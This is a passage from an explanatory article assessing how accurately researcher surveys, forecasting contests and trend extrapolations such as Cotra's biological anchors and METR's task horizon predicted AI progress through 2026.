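| Outrun the best humans over 5 km | 10 | Disputed | A robot reportedly ran the 2026 Beijing half-marathon at faster than the human 5 km record pace, but not against elite runners |
| Write simple Python algorithms | 10 | Disputed | Easy for coding models, which had seen such algorithms in training |
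| Compose a US Top 40 song | 10 | Disputed | An AI-generated song topped a Billboard country download chart in 2025, which takes far fewer sales |
| Imitate a new Taylor Swift song | 10 | Disputed | In a 2025 Deezer survey 97% of listeners failed to pick out AI music, but it did not imitate one artist |
| Explain a machine's moves in any game | 10 | Disputed | Chatbots explain fluently, but perhaps not for every game |
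| Discover the physics of a virtual world | 10 | Disputed | Language models have recovered altered laws from simulated measurements, but not by exploring a world |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 4 | No | Humans were still ahead in 2023, with no publicised win since |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 5 | No | EfficientZero, a notably fast learner, needed two hours |
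| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 | No | Robots fold mixed laundry in demonstrations, but slowly |
| Handle a bank's phone calls like a human | 6 | No | Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts linked to its voice bot in 2025 |
| Beat top Go players after 50,000 practice games | 8.5 | No | AlphaGo Zero used millions |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | No | Robots have built small brick structures only |

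Nine of the 28 tasks have clearly been met, six have not, and 13 are disputed. Interpolating between the respondents' stated probabilities gives an expected total of about 18 by the summer of 2026. The actual total is nine if the wording is read strictly, which would make the respondents far too optimistic, but it could be as high as 22 on a generous reading, which would make them slightly too cautious.

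Surveyed researchers gave AI at least a 90% chance of doing each of nine tasks by 2026, so if their forecasts were accurate, AI should have managed about eight. It has clearly managed three (poker, grouping pictures and answering factoid questions), and StarCraft and sorting are disputed. It has not managed Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari test, laundry or phone banking.

The respondents were also badly wrong in the other direction about the Putnam competition, a very hard undergraduate mathematics contest. Their median forecast for when AI would match its best entrants was 2051, and they gave only a 10% chance of this happening by 2031. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. The other three tasks (deciphering an unknown language, writing a bestselling novel and routinely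 proving publishable theorems) have median forecasts of 2036 or later.

Over all 32 tasks, the Brier score at ten years is between 0.27 and 0.33, depending on the disputed rulings. Allowing Levermore's extra year lowers the bottom of that range to 0.25. Either way, the forecasts no longer do better than always saying 50%. Ten of the 13 disputed rulings don't affect the score, because the forecasts for those tasks were 50% at ten years, which scores 0.25 whatever happened.

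Laboratories' lack of interest in tasks such as Angry Birds may explain part of this failure. In 2023 Levermore guessed a 40–50% chance that leading laboratories could have managed two of Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari test, laundry and Go within a year of trying. If Angry Birds and the Atari test were feasible, the ten-year score would fall by 0.05. He also noted that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics. Results since then mostly fit that pattern, except for running robots.

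### Did the 2016 respondents just get lucky?

The best-known account of the survey's record is *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander at first thought the 2016 forecasts looked "just right". He counted six tasks that the respondents had dated too early and six too late, and only Angry Birds had missed the date by which they gave it a 90% chance. He changed his mind after looking at the second survey, from the summer of 2022, which put the same questions to mostly different people.

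The 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after the poker program Pluribus beat top professionals. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and, by Alexander's count, accomplished five tasks that respondents had thought were four to ten years away. In total, AI accomplished nine tasks earlier than the median forecasts and none later. It accomplished eight of the nine before the date by which respondents had given it even a 10% chance of doing so.

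Alexander's explanation draws on Platt's Law, the observation that people always place transformative AI about 30 years in the future. Perhaps the respondents were not estimating dates, and "six years" meant that a problem seemed moderately hard. If so, they would say six years in both 2016 and 2022, and anyone asked six years before the breakthrough would look prescient. Their predicted dates would move six years later between the surveys, while people with a real date in mind would leave it unchanged. The predicted date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the two.

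The count of nine milestones reached early and none late is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the earliest median in the 2022 survey was 2024 and nothing could have been late when Alexander was writing in 2023. Three of those medians have since passed without an undisputed success: Angry Birds in 2024, and StarCraft and the Python algorithms in 2025 (though Alexander counted the Python task as early). The eight very early arrivals are stronger evidence against the survey's accuracy, although some had happened before the survey and ChatGPT accounted for most of the rest.

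Levermore, replying to Alexander, agreed that the 2022 respondents seemed poorly informed about recent work, but he thought some of their medians had moved sensibly closer. The Putnam median, for example, fell from 2051 to 2027, much nearer the truth, though Alexander treated the change as one of three outliers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, which recontacted people from the 2016 round, found that they expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. This counts against the idea that respondents only push dates back.

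Alexander still thought surveys provided some information. Even in 2022, the order in which respondents expected AI to become able to do tasks had a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. Combining surveys with other methods, he put transformative AI 10 to 40 years away. Later, in *My AI Opinions*, he gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, an easier standard than doing everything humans can.

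### The dates for human-level AI

Nobody can check the surveys' HLMI dates in the same way yet, because they are all in the future. Respondents also gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Responses analysed | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
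| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the two columns should be close together, because a machine that meets the HLMI standard for every task can also do every job, but they are between 56 and 104 years apart. Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date as including economic deployment, but the question was about what machines could do, not whether employers would adopt them. The gap is therefore weak evidence that researchers expect a long delay between capability and use.

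Question order may explain part of the gap. Alexander points out that the question about all occupations came after questions about particular jobs, which may have led people to think of harder cases. The latest survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions into a single estimate, and finds that the HLMI date has received far more publicity than the later date for all occupations.

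Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2016, when respondents were asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 40 years. When they were asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. For an AI song good enough for the Top 40, the median date was ten years away, but the median probability within ten years was only 27.5%. The first answer implies a 50% probability, so its Brier score is 0.25 whether or not an AI song meets that standard by the deadline. The second answer's score is 0.08 if none does and 0.53 if one does, with lower scores being better. Levermore checked ten tasks and found that asking for a probability produced later forecasts in five, earlier forecasts in two and the same forecasts in three. For AGI, Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays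 fixed.

The headline date can also change with the method of combining answers. The median answer of 40 years implies 2056, while averaging the fitted curves gives 2061. In the same survey, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74, a gap larger than the headline date has moved since then.

Some of that movement probably reflects real developments in AI. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the HLMI date moved 13 years closer while the full-automation date moved 48 years closer. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those in earlier rounds. But Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, recruited from six publication venues instead of two, so the 13-year shift may reflect both changed opinions and a different set of respondents.

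The organisers collected the most recent answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. (Portfolio gives the 2022 HLMI date as 2059, a year earlier than the 2023 study implies.) The response rate had fallen to 10%, from 21% in 2016. The organisers also suspect that the sample underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues they sampled. Those researchers may know more than most about what is coming, but they also have more reason to be optimistic.

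## How well did forecasters predict AI test results from 2021 to 2026?

People who answered the surveys of AI researchers had nothing to lose by answering carelessly. Since 2021, several groups have given forecasters a reason to be accurate, whether money, a public ranking or their reputation. Most of these contests ask about scores on named tests, which are easier to judge than whether AI can "fold laundry as well as a shop employee", as one survey question asked.

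### The MATH and MMLU contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH contains free-response problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can recognise images that someone has subtly altered to fool it. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a probability distribution for each score and competed for $5,000 per question.

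Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) describes the first results. The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, but the best system scored about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than expected, but progress on the altered images was somewhat slower.

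The forecasters' 38-point miss on MATH was partly bad luck. Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the same forecast would have been slightly too optimistic. But the forecasters had also treated a score like Minerva's as nearly impossible. Their forecast for June 2025 was a little over 50%, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high. Google reached that level three years early, and by June 2025 the best models scored above 90%.

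These forecasters may have been poor, or Hypermind's software may have made their forecasts worse by limiting how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant with a strong forecasting record, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result without that limit. He was fairly sure that his MATH forecast would have failed anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a separate forecast of the MATH record in 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

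Forecasters did much better the following year. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) compares several sets of predictions for June 2023, including his own from July 2022. Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and accuracy on MMLU reached 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their median for MMLU was only 72.5% in July 2022, and the result again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt had warned them publicly that combining two existing methods would give about 74%.

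Even a numerical test needs careful rules about which results count. Soon after the 2023 deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code. That score would not have counted, because the test's designers had assumed that nobody would use a calculator.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They made predictions, tried to persuade each other and revised their forecasts. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, which FRI reviewed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had assigned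 to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These averages look worse than they are. If each figure is the probability forecasters gave to AI doing at least as well as it did, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only 50%, because half of all results should land above the median forecast. If the four questions were independent, such a forecaster would average as low as the experts about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters about 0.1% of the time. But better language models raised the scores on all four, so the real chances are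 higher. The experts may therefore have been unlucky, but bad luck is a less likely explanation for the superforecasters' average.

The experts' lead doesn't necessarily show that they knew more, because anyone who expected every technology to advance quickly would also have beaten the superforecasters on AI. Experts in climate technology were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, but their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The climate experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

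Across all 38 questions, FRI found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual participants.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that superforecasters earn their title mainly on geopolitical questions. Their skill on those questions persists for years, but it may not transfer well to a field in which a single paper can multiply a score by seven. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva reached in summer 2022. They raised it in the second stage. Steinhardt suspects that some AI experts did better in the first stage only because they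 heard about Minerva in time.

He still ranked the experts above the superforecasters on these benchmarks, partly because he thought the experts' forecasts were closer to the Metaculus forecasts of mid-2023, which were made with an extra year of information. Casual conversations had earlier given him the impression that experts were even worse than generalists, but he thinks researchers forecast better when they are asked for formal probabilities and rewarded for accuracy.

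### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, have long disagreed about how abruptly AI will advance. In November 2021 they looked for a question that would resolve soon and on which they differed. They found one: whether an AI system would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. They staked what Christiano called "epistemic credit" rather than money.

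The system had to exist before the contest and work within the usual time limits. An existing challenge on the same subject also required developers to release the system publicly beforehand, but Yudkowsky refused to include that condition, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle". In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level, and Google DeepMind soon announced the same for one of its own. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Neither company had released its model to the public, so Yudkowsky might have lost if the extra condition had applied. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won.

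Other people had forecast nearly the same event, which allows a comparison.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability of gold by 2025 | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in FRI's tournament | 2022 | 2.3% | 3.77 |
| Christiano | 2021 | 8% | 2.53 |
| AI experts in FRI's tournament | 2022 | 8.6% | 2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | 16% | 1.83 |

All four scored worse than the 0.69 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Even traders who had seen years of progress were unsure. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, the price was 45% at some point after a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal level in July 2024.

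Yudkowsky's win is weak evidence that he is the better forecaster. He had given a system winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so by the usual rule for combining experts, someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no system had won gold, the same rule would have shifted the weights only about 10% in Christiano's favour. But both men had thought about the question for only a few hours, and Christiano agreed with a reader that it would be reasonable to adjust the weights much less.

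Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests, which didn't happen. Both companies' models failed on the sixth and hardest problem in 2025. DeepMind's system had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but it took far longer than the time limit, and Christiano's rule for identifying the hardest problem picked the third one that year. He had expected this sort of outcome, since in some years a contestant can win gold by solving only the four or five easiest problems.

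Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Few forecasters say beforehand how a surprising result would change their views, though doing so makes it harder to explain the result away later.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people. Most found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so the group expected unusually fast AI progress. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened, so two of the tests have two starting scores.

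| Question | Starting point | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | The median was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, with a human expert baseline of 1 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
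| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Will OpenAI raise its cybersecurity risk level to medium? | Low | 60% chance | Yes | On the right side |
| Will it raise its model-autonomy risk level to medium? | Low | 65% chance | Yes | On the right side |
| Will it raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to high? | Medium | 30% chance | Yes | Too low |
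| Will it raise its persuasion risk level to high? | Medium | 40% chance | Void: OpenAI dropped the category | Not scorable |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks. That seems fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but less so for OSWorld, whose result Epoch AI raised from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The RE-Bench forecast may be less accurate than it looks, because the result comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher.

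The three risk questions that resolved have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. Most of the error came from the weapons question. Forecasters argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's standard by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and forecasters underestimated how soon that would happen.

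Revenue was the largest surprise. Part of the error came from the outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting point, but it grew almost fivefold. They underestimated how much customers would spend on AI in the next twelve months even though they expected human-level machines within a few years.

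Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant. The survey therefore gives no good reason to prefer either group's dates for HLMI.

### FRI's panel and the dates for general AI

FRI's newest project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. One round asked them to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems after the round closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

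In spring 2026 the panel predicted METR's task horizon, using a stricter version in which the model must succeed 80% of the time. The longest horizon was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also from FRI, reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast, though the question stays open until the end of 2026.

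The superforecasters on this panel no longer look more cautious than the experts. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon is 2028, while the experts' is 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the same two medians for when AI will beat superforecasters at forecasting. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in how people see them.) The 2022 gap between the groups may therefore tell us little about which one to trust now.

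ForecastBench is FRI's test of how well AI systems predict real events compared with a group of superforecasters from 2024. In July 2026 FRI announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It found no statistically significant difference between the leading systems and the superforecasters.

Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and that a system can score well on them by copying the market price, which forecasters receive. Such a score shows little about the system's own judgement. Dominus found that none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard reliably beat the market price after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The panel's dates for AI beating superforecasters remain unresolved.

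Forecasts of AGI will take even longer to check. The median expert on FRI's panel gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. FRI counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

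Asking what panellists will agree on is also different from asking about AI itself. Readers of FRI's *Introducing LEAP* objected that FRI had confused the two when presenting an earlier result, and FRI corrected its report.

Metaculus asks forecasters directly when general AI will arrive. Its harder question requires one system to pass several tests, including a long conversation with suspicious judges and the assembly of a model car. According to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the median forecast was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2031 by December 2024. By late July 2026 it had moved slightly later, to October 2032, despite large gains on benchmarks. Forecasters may now think robotics is the bottleneck, or they may always feel that AGI is about six years away. The median for an easier question, on "weakly general" AI, was August 2028 in late July 2026.

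### Is underestimation general?

The best evidence comes from a tournament with 111 questions, which Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias in either direction. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies.

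If Prieto had looked only at benchmarks, he would have concluded that forecasters were too cautious about AI. But he doubts that all the other questions measured AI progress well. Some concerned the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others counted papers over about six months, and conference deadlines can affect such counts more than growth in the field does. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

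The later contests fit only part of this pattern. Forecasters still underestimated scores on several benchmarks, but those in the AI Digest survey also underestimated revenue, by almost half. They overestimated public concern and were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Across the contests, forecasters underestimated results most on language and mathematics tests in 2021 and 2022. They have continued to underestimate results on some tests of coding and computer use, but they overestimated results on image robustness and SWE-bench Verified.

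### Why did forecasters miss?

One likely reason is that forecasters anchored on slow past progress. When Steinhardt's contest began, the creators of MATH had found that larger models improved only slowly on it. Hypermind also displayed the current score, and one participant suspected that this led poorly informed forecasters to predict lower scores. FRI's latest panel may have made a similar mistake. The rise it forecast, from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, would mean doubling about every seven months. METR estimates that its standard task horizon doubled at that pace on average from 2019 to 2025, but has doubled considerably faster since 2024.

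However, past progress is often a good guide. In FRI's 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The rule did well partly because many of the 38 questions concerned things that change slowly. The Olympiad had almost no trend to extend, as Christiano pointed out when he made his forecast.

Forecasters' ignorance of new methods explains the MATH result better. The published scores in 2021 came from models that answered without writing out their reasoning. Minerva had trained on a large amount of mathematical text, worked through each problem step by step, and chose the most common answer from many attempts. Forecasters couldn't have known exactly how these methods would combine, but they could have allowed for a jump. One of Steinhardt's readers noted that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49%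 within a year of the test's release. Once forecasters knew about Minerva, their predictions for 2023 were much better. The people who predicted FrontierMath well for 2025 already knew about models that reason at length before answering.

New methods explain less of the error on LiveCodeBench Pro, because the panel's experts had known about reasoning models for about a year. They don't explain the error on Cybench either. Epoch AI read some forecasters' reasons and found that many hadn't used the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores for fear of scrutiny.

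The choice of tests matters too. Researchers build new benchmarks from problems that current systems fail, so scores start low and have room to rise. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do. Forecasting contests then use these new tests because people find them interesting. Of Steinhardt's four tests, progress fell short of the forecast only on adversarial CIFAR-10, an older test on which researchers had already spent years looking for the easy improvements.

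But forecasters who expect rapid improvement from a low starting score sometimes expect too much. Many people who predicted SWE-bench Verified scores argued that companies were training their models for the benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly after the first gains. Epoch AI found these arguments reasonable and couldn't explain why the result was only 80.9%. It doubted that faulty questions were to blame. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved problems honestly would therefore score at most about 84%, so the median forecast of 88% may have been unreachable.

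Some forecasts for FrontierMath were too optimistic. Epoch AI had estimated that existing models could together solve up to 70% of the problems if given unlimited attempts. On Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, one commenter inferred from this that a single model might reach the same score without retries. The best result by the deadline was 40.7%.

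## Did extrapolating trends work better than asking people?

Extrapolation replaces a forecaster's overall judgement with a calculation. The forecaster chooses a quantity that has grown steadily, fits a growth rate to it, chooses the level at which the event should happen, and reads off the date. If the quantity doubles every D months, then

wait in months = D × log₂(threshold / current level).

One trend that can be extrapolated is METR's task horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour, and METR estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from one hour. At that rate, the horizon would reach a month after 52 months, in the middle of 2029.

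Some errors move the forecast date more than others. If the threshold or the starting level is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time, which is seven months here. An error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait, so a four-month doubling time would bring the date forward to summer 2027. The forecast may also assume the wrong shape for the curve. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from seven months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 months. No formula can correct for measuring the wrong quantity, since a model might pass every month-long test and still be unable to do a month of anybody's job.

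Even the growth rate can be hard to measure. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) cites a later estimate of about six months, based on more data. Over five years, computation would grow about 200,000-fold at the first rate and about 1,000-fold at the second. Epoch AI found evidence that the faster trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published it.

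### Biological anchors

The best-known extrapolation of the early 2020s was *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when developers might be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured computation in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

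Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. She made six estimates, called biological anchors, and weighted them by plausibility.

| Anchor | What training would take | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, learning from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
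| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% allowed for the possibility that all six were far too low. ("Horizon" here means how much experience a network needs before it can tell whether a change has helped, which is different from METR's measure.)

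Cotra then projected three trends. A dollar would buy twice as much computation every 2.5 years. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double about every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years. Combining everything gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

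Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. Her two most important reasons were that she now thought a model could be transformative if it automated most of machine-learning research, and that she no longer thought it would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Most of the ten-year shift therefore seems to have come from rethinking what a transformative model must do, more than from new data on the trends. She also noted that she might be updating too slowly because she wanted to protect her reputation, or too quickly because most of her friends expected AI soon.

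The trend inputs are the part of the report that can be checked.

| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later evidence | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ FLOP | Nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP | Almost 10 times too low |
| Yearly gain in computation per dollar | 32% | 35–60% | Slightly to moderately too slow |
| Cost of the largest training run by 2025 | $1 billion | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 | Up to 2.5 times too high |
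| Yearly growth in spending from 2025 | 1.4-fold | About 2.5-fold in the years up to 2025 | Too slow if that pace continues |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | About 30% | About 200% | Roughly 65 times too low after five years |

Cotra found the first error herself in 2022. She had used the price and speed of an older chip, overlooked the discounts that large companies get, and assumed that developers would use a third of a chip's capacity when they were using about half.

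The error about algorithms threw the forecast off most. Cotra relied mainly on a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. That amount fell 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She then chose a slower rate because she thought researchers would improve faster on narrow tasks with clear tests than on anything as broad as transformative AI. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains why this adjustment went in the wrong direction. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and later research found much faster gains on hard tasks, where there was more left to improve.

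Cotra's three growth rates multiply to about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude (a trillion-fold increase) takes about 31 years to close. Alexander gives the actual growth rate as 10.7-fold a year, which would close the same gap in less than 12 years.

Alexander concludes that the method was sound and that one bad parameter ruined the result. He writes that putting Epoch AI's growth figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up research, gives AGI in 2030. But his account leaves out a second change behind that date. When John Crox did the calculation in 2025, Epoch AI's figures alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation required about 5,000-fold, based on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved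 the date to 2032. The two together gave late 2028, or about 2030 as an average over several scenarios.

So the threshold mattered at least as much as the growth rate. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* similarly objects that the computation needed for AGI was the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*, questioned Cotra's guess at how far machine learning lags behind the brain, which was based partly on comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same figure 20 years earlier or later, although algorithms changed enormously over that time.

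Alexander replies to doubts about the anchors by noting that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The result therefore doesn't depend on how the anchors are weighted, but nobody will know whether the middle anchor is right until someone trains the kind of model being forecast.

Cotra reported a wide range of medians, from 2040 with aggressive inputs to 2090 with conservative ones, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. But she used a probability distribution for the threshold and only single values for several of the trends. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned in 2022 that this made the model overconfident. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she also spent most of her time on the threshold and relatively little on the trends.

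### METR's task horizon

METR's forecast involves fewer assumptions. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's horizon is the time at which that chance is 50%. In March 2025 METR reported that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

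Progress soon outpaced that trend. Extrapolated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, the trend gave a horizon of a little over three hours a year later, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

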